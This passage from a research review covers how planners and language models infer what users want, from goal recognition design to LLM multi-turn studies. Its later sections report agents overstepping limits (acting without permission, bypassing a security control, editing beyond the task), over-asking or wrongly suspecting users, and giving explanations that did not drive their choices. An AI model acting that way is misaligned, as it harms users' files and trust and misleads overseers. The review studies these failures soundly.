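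Habits are a third reason actors deviate from a planner's predictions. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who could walk to the grocery east and then north, or north and then east. Both routes take the same time, but this person always starts north, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work. A recogniser based only on efficiency would assign equal probability to work and the grocery.

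Their method learns from examples how the actor usually behaves when pursuing each goal, then picks the goal whose usual behaviour best matches the new observations. They tested it on simulated actors with a habit like this one and two possible goals, giving it the first 20 to 40 per cent of each path. The new method had an F1 score of 1, meaning perfect recognition, while a recogniser that had learned efficient behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about as well as guessing. When actors took the shortest path and the recognisers were given only the first tenth of it, the efficiency-based recogniser did slightly better with two goals, scoring 0.80 against 0.73 for the simplest version of the new method.

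An agent could use such a method to learn that a particular user always copies files to the desktop before deleting them. It would need examples of that user's past behaviour, each labelled with the correct goal, and a log of requests does not contain those labels. The method also chooses from a fixed list of goals, and Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated probabilities to future work. It would make errors when people's habits differ from those in the examples. If a visitor staying at the same house walked east to the grocery, the recogniser would infer that the visitor was going to work.

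## Ambiguity that more observation cannot remove (2014–2024)

Even with accurate priors and a good model of the actor, a recogniser can fail to identify a goal, because people with different goals sometimes do exactly the same things. Watching longer helps only if their actions eventually differ. If the actions differ too late, a designer may be able to change the setting so that they differ sooner, or the recogniser can ask the person what their goal is.

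### How long a goal can stay hidden

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measured how far an actor can get without revealing the goal. Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, one gate for domestic flights and one for international. If the hall is treated as a five-by-five grid, passengers enter at the middle of the bottom row and move one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The domestic gate is in the top left corner and the international gate is in the top right, each six steps from the entrance, four up and two across.

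A passenger who walks straight up the middle is on a shortest route to both gates for four steps. Only the fifth step, to the left or right, reveals which gate it is. The hall's worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is therefore 4. In general, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions π that could begin a cheapest plan for two different goals:

wcd = max { |π| : π begins a cheapest plan for G′ and a cheapest plan for G″, where G′ ≠ G″ }

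Adding a barrier directly above the entrance square forces passengers to turn left or right at once. Someone going to the domestic gate can step left, walk up four squares and step left again, and the route to the international gate is the mirror image. Both routes still take six steps, but the first step now reveals the gate, so the wcd is 0.

Listing every route would take too long in larger problems, so Keren and colleagues use a planner. It finds routes for two imaginary actors with different goals and counts each step they take together as slightly shorter. The reduction must be too small to make a detour worthwhile, which in the hall means less than a sixth of a step. The two actors then stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the number of steps before they part is the wcd. With more than two goals, the method compares every pair and takes the longest shared path.

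To reduce the wcd, the search removes actions from the longest shared path without making any goal harder to reach. It found an improvement in 47 per cent of one set of grid problems and 21 per cent of another, but in only 14 per cent of delivery problems and 9 per cent of block-spelling problems. The search usually finished within its 30-minute limit, so lack of time explains only some of the failures. Often there was no way to reveal the goal sooner without making a goal harder to reach.

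The method also depends on actors taking the shortest route. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019), passengers may waste up to two steps. Such a passenger can step left, go up one square, return to the middle column and walk to the top. After these six steps, either gate is still two steps away. The wcd is therefore 6 with or without the barrier, and the redesign for these passengers needs three barriers.

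An observer who cannot see every step may also need more sensors. For the agent in the audit case, permission to read the user's other drive could serve as an extra sensor, because the agent would see an archive folder there as soon as the user created it.

Harman and Simoens, in *Solving Navigation-Based Goal Recognition Design Problems with Action Graphs*, knew of no realistic use for blocking people's actions outside navigation. Software may be an exception, since its designers decide what users can do. A user who wants to archive old reports and one who wants to delete them might both open a folder, sort the reports by date and select the old ones, so the first three steps wouldn't reveal the goal. If the opening screen offered "Archive old reports" and "Delete expired reports" instead, the first click would reveal it. Designers can also use these methods to hide goals, which *Generalising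 Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) calls goal privacy.

But no redesign of this kind can distinguish between people who want the same result for different reasons. A user following the retention policy and a user hiding evidence click the same button and end up with the same folder. Keren and colleagues define a goal as a state of the world, so by their definition these two users have the same goal.

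### Asking about the plan that divides the hypotheses

A recogniser that cannot change the setting can question the actor. Van Beek and Cohen's system stopped asking once all the remaining plans called for the same reply. In *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017), Mirsky, Stern and colleagues instead try to narrow the hypotheses as far as possible with few questions.

One test uses a simulated chemistry laboratory, in which students have to find out which of four substances react. Most students mix the substances in pairs, but some put all four in one flask. A student who has combined two of them could be starting either approach. Students also make mistakes and pursue several goals at once, which adds more possible explanations. After only seven actions, there were more than 11,000 on average.

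Mirsky and colleagues ask the student about a single plan that may appear in many hypotheses. Asking the student to describe everything they are doing would take too long and invite errors. Asking whether one complete hypothesis is right would nearly always get a "no", which would rule out only that hypothesis and leave thousands.

Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses. Asking about a plan that appears in four of them leaves four hypotheses, whatever the answer. If the plan appears in only one, the answer will be "no" seven times out of eight, leaving seven hypotheses. Halving the possibilities gains one bit of information, so the first question gains 1 bit, while the second gains about 0.54 bits on average. Choosing the plan with the highest expected gain took significantly fewer questions than the other strategies tested. If every question halved the set, 14 questions would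 be enough to find one hypothesis among 11,000.

The answers are hard to use correctly because a hypothesis may describe only part of a plan. Suppose a student confirms a plan to mix pairs, starting with A and B. Another hypothesis might specify only that the student will finish with C and D. It does not contain the confirmed plan, but both may be partial descriptions of the same plan. After a "yes", the recogniser therefore keeps every hypothesis with a plan that could still turn out to be the confirmed one. After a "no", it drops every hypothesis that contains the rejected plan or a more detailed version of it.

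Mirsky and colleagues prove that this process never discards the right hypothesis if the initial set is complete and the answers are correct. A single false answer can permanently remove the true hypothesis, and a user who is hiding evidence has a reason to give one. Their tests used records of earlier students' work, so they do not show how well students understand such questions.

### Different wants, different mistakes, same behaviour

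A recogniser that allows for mistakes has to assume what kind of mistakes people make, because otherwise any behaviour fits any goal.

The clearest results come from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. If a person doesn't care about anything, all actions are equally good, so whatever they do is optimal.

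Researchers can rule out the zero reward by preferring a reward under which the person's behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. They can also observe the person in more situations. For example, someone who deletes files only when the disk is nearly full probably wants space. But both methods assume that the person is good at acting on what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then a pair fits when

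p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation could not add anything. Every reward R is still compatible with π, because a planner can produce π regardless of what the person wants.

Take the user who deletes the only copy of some drafts in the mistaken belief that there are backups. All of these explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
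|---|---|
| A tidy folder, with the drafts safe | Sensibly, given the false belief about backups |
| Nothing | By a routine that ignores what the user wants |
| To do exactly what they do, in every situation | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do, in every situation | As badly as possible |
| An untidy folder, with the drafts lost | By doing what a sensible person with the same false belief would do to get the opposite |

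Most people would pick the explanation with the false belief and dismiss the rest as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether a preference for simple explanations would do the same. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it.

For any pair that fits, applying p to R gives the policy, so the pair's description cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. The explanations in which the user wants nothing, acts perfectly or acts as badly as possible are among the simplest because they come close to that minimum. A programmer could build each one from the policy with a few extra lines, such as "reward whatever the person does".

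The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need many details like that. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

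The table's last row does not depend on the conjecture. Write −p for the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits exactly as well as the original and is about as simple, since it differs only by two minus signs. So even if the sensible explanation turned out to be simple, simplicity would not distinguish it from one in which the user wants the opposite.

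Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to reasonable programming languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Without this limit, someone could avoid these results by inventing a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character code. The restriction seems fair, because a language built to favour the right answer would already have to contain it.

### The price of assuming that people make sense

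Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would let a recogniser infer the rest from enough data.

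Quite weak assumptions can make these alternative explanations unlikely. If people usually act in favour of what they want, the two explanations that reverse the user's wants become very unlikely. If people want outcomes and not just their own actions, it also becomes unlikely that the user simply wants to perform the actions we observe. These assumptions also make a user's request useful evidence, because it normally describes what they want. Without them, as in the formal argument, a request is only one more action, and a user who always chose badly would ask for the opposite of what they want.

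More observation cannot correct a wrong assumption of this kind. A common assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. Suppose a recogniser assumes that users pick the right command nine times in ten and that each slip is independent. A user who wants to archive three folders presses "Clear" for each one, wrongly believing that it archives files when it deletes them. Each press favours deletion by 9 to 1. The recogniser treats the presses as independent evidence, although all three come from the same false belief, so it multiplies the odds to 729 to 1. If the two goals started out equally likely, it is now 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong one.

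A more flexible model could allow for repeated misunderstandings, but it would then need more data, or have to ask a question, to tell a misunderstanding from a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what people want can lead to "disastrous decisions with high confidence".

The designer's idea of a mistake may also differ from the user's. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. According to Masters and Vered's survey, recognisers usually judge an actor's efficiency by the observer's criteria rather than the actor's. A user who makes three copies of every file before deleting it may look wasteful to an agent that counts operations, but the user may care more about safety than time.

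### When the right goal is not on the list

Even good assumptions about people do not help if the recogniser never considers the right goal. The field has given this problem little attention. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues) defines the task with the true goal among the candidates. Masters and Vered compare goal recognition papers on 17 properties, including whether a method allows for several goals or noisy observations, but not whether it allows for an unlisted goal. They suggest that problem for future work at the end of their paper.

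In the earlier example, a user says "clear out the old reports" and means that some automatic emails should be switched off. The agent considers only archiving, deletion and concealment, with the probabilities calculated earlier: 42, 54 and 4 per cent. The user then adds three remarks: the Monday ones are the worst, people who have left the company still get them, and everyone is tired of them.

Suppose each remark is very unlikely on all three readings. A user who wants archiving or concealment would make it one time in 10,000, a user who wants deletion four times in 10,000, and a user who wants the emails stopped one time in 100. Suppose too that the remarks are independent once the goal is known, and that the email reading would have had a probability of 0.1 per cent after the original request. These figures are invented.

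| Evidence so far | Deletion, if the email goal is missing | Deletion, if it is on the list | Email goal, if it is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 54% | 54% | 0.1% |
| One remark | 82% | 79% | 4% |
| Two remarks | 95% | 45% | 52% |
| Three remarks | 98.7% | 3% | 97% |

Without the email goal, the agent's confidence in deletion passes the 98 per cent threshold for deleting without asking. Every remark is evidence that the agent has misunderstood, but deletion fits the remarks slightly less badly than the other two goals do. With the email goal on the list, the same remarks lead the agent to the right answer, even though it initially gave that goal a probability of one in a thousand.

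The agent could notice the problem by checking how likely the remarks are before scaling the posteriors to add up to 100 per cent. On its three readings, the chance of hearing all three remarks is about 1 in 30 billion. But a low probability alone does not show that the agent has misunderstood, because almost any exact series of sentences is improbable. The agent would have to compare the figure with how improbable users' remarks usually are when it has understood them correctly.

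### Proposing goals along the way

An alternative is to keep adding goals as evidence arrives. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents a recogniser that does this for a game of spelling words with lettered blocks. Earlier versions of the task gave the recogniser 5 to 20 possible words. Here, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which allowed 145 to 807 words.

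After each move, the recogniser goes through four steps:

1. It proposes a few new words, mostly by completing the letters that the player has just stacked.
2. It gives each new word a weight according to how well that goal explains all the moves so far. The weight also corrects for how easily the word came up as a proposal.
3. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses using the latest move.
4. It keeps a small sample of the guesses, favouring those with higher weights.

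In one example, a player puts I on top of N, and the recogniser proposes "pink". The player then puts T on top of P. Someone spelling "pink" would have to take the T off again to use the P, so the recogniser drops the word.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the system with 100 people, who could add or remove guesses as they watched. They scored the overlap between two sets of guesses from 0 to 1. The system's highest score against people's guesses was about 0.35, when it kept only two guesses at a time. A recogniser that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that proposed words without checking them against the player's moves scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two groups of people scored 0.44 against each other, so the system missed much of how people guess.

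Checking the proposals helped most when they were poor. One crude method completed a stack of blocks chosen partly at random. When the recogniser kept five guesses, this method gave the right word an average probability of 7 per cent without checking and 16 per cent with it. Even with the best proposals, the average was only 15 to 18 per cent. These averages include early moves, when many words were possible, but an agent with such low confidence should seldom act without asking.

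People were slower than the system to give up a misleading first impression. In one scenario, early moves suggested "atom" or "custom", and people kept favouring those words after later moves made them unlikely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 139 of the 800 sets of responses because people had added guesses but never removed any, which the researchers took as a failure to follow instructions. The true effect may be larger, because some of those people may have still believed their first guesses.

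In the audit case, an agent that proposed new goals after each remark could have thought of the emails when the user mentioned Mondays. It would then have to reconsider the original request, as the block-word system does, to avoid choosing the new goal based on the latest remark alone.

The game is still much easier than a real request, because a dictionary contains every possible goal and partly built words suggest how to finish them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues plan to use language models to learn which smaller goals tend to occur together in other settings. A language model could propose more than three readings of "clear out the old reports", but they might all be about files in a folder.

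## How language models misread goals in tests and in use (2024–2026)

Language models infer a user's goal from the request itself and from what they learned about people in training, without a plan library or a planner. Researchers can measure how well this works by giving a model problems whose true goal is already known. In everyday use, they don't have a known goal to check against, so the evidence is mostly what users notice and complain about.

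### Goal recognition with the answer known

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on standard problems from planning research. The models got no worked examples ("zero-shot"), but they did get a list of candidate goals, so they never had to come up with the right one themselves.

| Problem | Candidate goals (average) | Actions in a full plan (average) |
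|---|---|---|
| Simple campus setting | 2 | 5 |
| Stacking blocks | 20 | 15 |
| Drivers, trucks and packages | 7 | 22 |
| Dock-worker robots | 7 | 52 |

In each problem, the model saw between 10 and 100 per cent of the actor's actions, in order but with gaps. The prompt described the possible actions, the starting position, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give each goal a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then list every goal with the highest score and explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was on the list.

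For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues ran a conventional recogniser based on landmarks. A landmark is an action that every plan for a goal must include. Every plan for archiving the drafts includes putting them in the archive, for example, but not every plan includes creating an archive folder, because one may already exist. The recogniser works out each goal's landmarks in advance and then calculates

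score(G) = landmarks of G observed so far / all landmarks of G

A goal with four landmarks, three of them observed, scores 0.75. The recogniser picks the goal with the highest score. Each newly observed landmark can only raise a goal's score, so the true goal's score tends to rise above the others as more landmarks are observed.

The language models did not all improve in this way. Across the four kinds of problem, the true goal was on the list this often:

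| Actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time, and GPT-OSS is a much smaller model that anyone can download. The fourth model, a small version of Qwen 3.5, often returned nothing usable and reached only 25 per cent with all the actions.

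GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 12 points between the first two rows, and GPT-5.4's dropped by 10, although more evidence should not make a recogniser less accurate. Gusmão and colleagues describe GPT-4o's accuracy as flat because it starts and ends at about 44 per cent.

The length of the lists explains much of the drop. On the block problems, after seeing 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-5.4 listed 6.4 goals on average and included the true goal 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for the same number of goals picked at random. After 30 per cent of the actions, it listed 2.5 goals and included the true one 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent at random. The extra actions therefore improved its lists relative to chance, but it also dropped the true goal more often. GPT-OSS shortened its list only from 6.6 goals to 4.6, and its accuracy stayed at 63 per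 cent.

List length also explains GPT-4o's perfect score on the campus problems, which Gusmão and colleagues credit to its knowledge of the world. When given only 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-4o listed an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals, and a list of both goals always includes the correct one.

A short list does not prove that a model was confident, because a goal scored 0.29 is left off when another scores 0.30, even though the scores barely differ. Gusmão and colleagues did not check whether the scores were well calibrated. Their evidence of overconfidence comes from reading the models' answers. In one case, GPT-5.4 narrowed the goals to four, including the true one, and then chose a single wrong goal after seeing 30 per cent of the actions.

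### Explanations that contradict the scores

GPT-4o's explanations often did not match its scores. In one block problem, GPT-4o had seen 70 per cent of the actions and wrote that block A must end up on block W. It then gave a score of 1.0 to a goal with block O on block W, which is impossible if A is on W. In another problem, the only observed action was putting down block D. GPT-4o gave every goal the same score and wrote that this was because none of them mentioned D, although several did.

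Such contradictions are easier to understand given the prompt, which required the models to write their scores before their reasoning. The written reasoning therefore could not have guided the scores. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order to keep a model's reasoning from swaying its scores, and they left testing the reverse order for later work.

The same order may have affected the ranking of the models. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900, little more than the answer required. GPT-OSS therefore probably reasoned at length before writing any scores, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o hardly did. If so, the table may understate what GPT-5.4 could do.

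The models were also not told that the list of actions had gaps, which could make a block appear to be picked up while another was still on top of it. Because of this, GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score, and Qwen 3.5 declared a sequence impossible and refused to answer. Records of a user's actions have gaps too, but a designer could tell the agent this.

For an agent, the contradictions matter more than the ranking. Suppose the agent in the audit case deletes the old reports and says it did so because the user had opened the retention policy. If it wrote that explanation after deciding, the policy may have played no part in the decision. The user might then accept the policy as a justification for the deletion without learning why the agent chose it.

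### Learning what one user wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models get to know a user over time, which is a different ability from recognising a goal from a single list of actions. The simulated user is booking flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, length, number of stops and price, and the user then reveals which one they prefer. The user's tastes stay the same throughout, but the model never sees them directly.

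A single choice rarely shows what a user cares about. Someone who takes the cheapest flight may want to save money or, if it is also the first flight of the day, to leave early. Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. They measured accuracy on new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

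| Recommender | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped much. Qiu and colleagues tested only older models, none from the generation trained to reason at length. People did not do well either, although they improved more than most of the models.

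The models made much better recommendations when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 real people. The recommendations were good almost from the start but still did not improve from round to round. Real people have predictable tastes, such as preferring cheaper flights, so a model can do well by guessing what most people want. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the same work, describes models falling back on rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

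A model with good average accuracy can therefore still have a serious fault. If 80 per cent of travellers want the cheapest flight, a model that always recommends it is right 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent get the wrong recommendation in every round, however often they choose something else. In the audit case, the agent would keep assuming that a user who always archives old files wants them deleted, because most users do.

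Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. In one, the models imitated an assistant that already knew the user's tastes and always recommended the right flight. In the other, they imitated the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. Imitating the program worked better. Gemma 2 9B reached 76 per cent after five rounds, compared with 61 per cent when it learned from correct answers.

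The first round helps explain this surprising result. Nobody could know at that point what the user likes, so an assistant that is always right teaches the model to be certain without evidence. The model needs to learn to make the guess that the evidence supports and change it later, as the Bayesian program does.

The skill partly carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the same Gemma model chose the right hotel 66 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent before any training. In a web shop with real products, its accuracy rose from 54 to 73 per cent. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach to asking questions, by having a model imitate a Bayesian teacher's questions and the beliefs the teacher forms from the answers.

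### Answering before the user has finished

Users often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

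Researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 conversations. When an instruction was split across several messages, the models performed on average 39 per cent worse than when they got it all at once. Models that got all the pieces together in a single list kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had not in itself made it much harder to understand.

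Models scored lower when they answered early. On the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. Early attempts were followed by lower scores even though they gave the model more chances to be right, since a conversation continued after a wrong answer and stopped after a correct one. But answering early may not have caused the lower scores, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early more often on problems that were misleading anyway.

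A second experiment is stronger evidence that the early answers themselves do harm. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user listed every piece of the instruction again in one message. GPT-4o then scored 77, up from 59 without the reminder. It scored 91 when it got the same list with no earlier conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

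Much of the text in these conversations was the model's own. Laban and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more assumptions, and that the model then confuses these assumptions with what the user asked for. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27 per cent longer than those written from a complete instruction. An agent can make the same mistake if it writes "I'll delete everything from before 2023" and later treats 2023 as the user's cut-off date. The earlier rule that a recogniser's own actions are not evidence of what the actor wants also applies to the recogniser's words.

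Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model whose training rewarded helpful answers and penalised evasive ones. In their view, the model goes wrong because it interprets everyone as if they were the average user, even though people express themselves in different ways. If the user leaves something out, the missing information is not in the conversation, so a larger model cannot recover it and can only make a better guess about the average user.

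That argument is convincing for the early turns and fits what Qiu and colleagues found with flights, but it does not explain why the final answers were wrong. By the end of a conversation in Laban and colleagues' test, the user had revealed every piece of the instruction, and the models could solve the problem when given those pieces in a list. To answer correctly, the models needed to drop a guess that later information had contradicted.

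Liu and colleagues add a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the first model sees it. They report that this substantially reduces the loss. The second model follows guidelines drawn from comparing failed conversations with successful ones. For example, one guideline is to assume users are dissatisfied with an answer unless they explicitly approve it. This works well in the simulation, where users continue only after a wrong answer. Real users also continue because they liked the answer and want something more, so the guideline may help less with them.

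### Users who change their minds

A newer test suggests that later models cope better with instructions that arrive in pieces, at least in some kinds of work. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took ordinary test problems and invented a conversation leading up to each one. The simulated user could reveal a detail late, correct a detail, or finish one task and switch to a related one. Every conversation ended with the original problem, so the researchers could mark the model's response against the original answer.

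GPT-5.5 gave the following percentages of correct answers:

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details revealed late | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details corrected | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On maths problems from the same collection, GPT-4.1 had fallen from 92 to 71 in the 2025 study. GPT-5.5 lost only three points when two details came late, although its conversations were also shorter and less fragmented. It lost 19 points on web search, but that drop is hard to interpret because it did better there with all six changes than with late details alone. There were only 100 search problems and 50 software problems, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

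Switching tasks caused the most trouble in maths and database queries. After a switch, the model has to keep the details that still apply and discard the rest. For example, a user might ask an agent to list all reports from before 2023, then to clear out the old ones. The user may mean "before 2023" by "old", or the date may have mattered only for the list.

A model can give a wrong final answer because it misread the goal, or because it understood the goal but made a mistake in the work. Tack and colleagues tested for misreading directly by asking GPT-5.1, after each turn of a maths conversation, what the user currently wanted. A second model compared the reply with the true request. GPT-5.1 was right 98 per cent of the time after two late details and 96 per cent after two corrections, but only 82 per cent after two switches.

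They also tried telling the model what the user wanted. On 100 database queries with two switches, GPT-5.5 got 65 per cent right on its own and 75 per cent when each turn restated the full current request. Without any switches, it got 80 per cent. When the model no longer had to work out the request, it therefore recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The remaining third, which amounts to five queries, persisted even though the model was given the right goal.

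Some failures had nothing to do with misreading the user's goal. GPT-5.1 fell from 72 per cent to zero on the software problems, mainly because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn searching through files. Counting those cases as misread requests would greatly overstate the problem.

### What users report

Researchers seldom know what a user wanted in real use, so Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) relied on users' own accounts in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts, many about coding, written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find cases where an agent had not carried out a task as its user expected, then sorted the 6,623 cases it found into 23 categories.

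None of the categories is for misread requests. These come closest:

| Category | What the agent did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Scope expansion | Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Planning failure | Made a plan that did not match the task | 117 | 1.8% |
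| Over-escalation | Asked when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2% |
| Role boundary violation | Acted outside the role it had | 52 | 0.8% |

Planning failure is the nearest match because its definition includes changing the goal, but the definition also includes making a plan too complicated. In Mittal and colleagues' example, an agent kept proposing to build a new email service when the user already had one. That agent may have understood the goal and chosen a poor way to reach it. The 117 reports are therefore not a count of misread goals, and some misread goals are probably in other categories.

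Users may be unable to tell the difference themselves. Someone who finds a folder of reports deleted cannot know from the result whether the agent thought they wanted deletion, knew they wanted an archive and made a mistake, or deleted the files as an extra favour. A Reddit post would most likely describe the missing files, and the classifier would have to assign a category from that description.

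The shares do not show how common each failure is. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. In a follow-up study, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked whether they had encountered them. The answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. Only about half of these users could describe a specific failure without prompting.

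### Permission that nobody gave

An agent can identify a user's goal correctly and still be wrong about what it may do to reach it. One Reddit user wanted an agent to give advice on a document without changing the text, but the agent began rewriting sections. It may well have been right that the user wanted a better document, though the user had not asked it to make the changes.

Complaints about agents that took a serious step without asking outnumbered complaints about unnecessary questions by more than three to one. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how often each problem occurs, because many people may not bother to post about unnecessary questions. Participants in the follow-up study gave such questions an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for agents that bypassed a security control.

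The participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Acting without permission was among the failures they judged both serious and hard to notice. Users see a needless question on the screen but may not notice for months that an agent changed a file outside the task, so their reports probably miss more unauthorized changes than needless questions. The ratings may exaggerate the link between how serious a failure is and how hard it is to notice, since people who had experienced a failure judged it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only read about it did.

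The conversation studies suggest two ways an agent could assume permission. It could mistake its own proposal for the user's instruction, as Laban and colleagues describe with assumptions in long answers. It could also mistake a reply for consent. Liu and colleagues report that models often read a user's next fragment of information as confirmation of what the model has just assumed. Suppose the agent writes that it will delete the superseded drafts, and the user replies, "The auditors come on Friday." The user may be agreeing, or may not have read the proposal.

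Agents can also misread goals in a third way, by relying on what the average user wants. If 95 of every 100 users would be happy for an agent to remove duplicate files while it tidies a folder, an agent that assumes permission will usually be right. But the other five users will lose files they had a reason to keep, and the agent can't tell who they are because neither group said anything about duplicates.

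### Suspicion, and the habit of reading for clues

Mittal and colleagues have no category for the opposite error, treating a harmless user as malicious. Complaints are a poor way to measure this error, because a user who gets a refusal may never learn that the agent suspected them. The goal recognition tests don't measure it either, because their candidate goals are arranging blocks and delivering packages, which nobody has a reason to hide.

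A model that assumes by default that its user is typical should seldom make this mistake, since most people who ask about old reports are innocent. But a model might also treat every detail in its input as a clue, as a reader treats the rope in Jack's closet. In the audit case, such a model would become suspicious if the folder contained an old email about a dispute with the auditors.

The effect could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of concealment is 4 per cent before the agent finds the email, and that such an email is twice as common in the folders of people with something to hide as in other people's. Finding it should raise the probability to about 8 per cent. An agent that read the email as a clue, and so treated it as 50 times as likely under concealment, would arrive at about 68 per cent. It could then come to suspect an innocent user because of a detail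 that deserved little weight.

Some results fit this conjecture. In one block problem, GPT-4o saw the actor pick up block P, wrote that this showed P was important, and favoured goals involving P, although P was not prominent in the true goal. Qiu and colleagues found that the untrained Gemma model was not sensitive to how much a user's choice revealed. For example, a choice between flights reveals much more about the user's price preference when the flights differ only in price than when they differ in every feature. A model that cannot tell these cases apart may also give too much weight to an incidental detail.

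Other results, however, show that models do not treat every detail as relevant, and that a detail's position can matter as much as its content. GPT-4o overlooked block D even though it was the only block in the evidence. Laban and colleagues found that models neglected the middle of a conversation. In summaries written after eight turns, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from the last turn and only 8 per cent each to those from the second and third. Gusmão and colleagues found similar neglect of goals in the middle of the list.

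None of these studies tested the conjecture, and each result has another possible explanation. GPT-4o may have focused on P because picking up a block is usually a step towards putting it somewhere. That inference relies on an assumption about efficient actors and has nothing to do with stories. A proper test would give a model the same audit request several times, with the email about the dispute sometimes in the user's message, sometimes in the folder and sometimes absent. A good recogniser should give the email more weight when the user chose to mention it. If the model became just as suspicious when the email was only in the folder, that would be evidence that it reads a folder as it would a story.

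## Whether stated confidence can be trusted (2022–2026)

To decide whether to act or ask for clarification, an agent needs a probability for each reading of a request. The easiest way to get one is to ask the language model. Researchers have tested the probabilities that models state since at least 2022, but mostly for whether a model's answers or work are correct, and seldom for what a person wants.

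### Scoring a set of guesses

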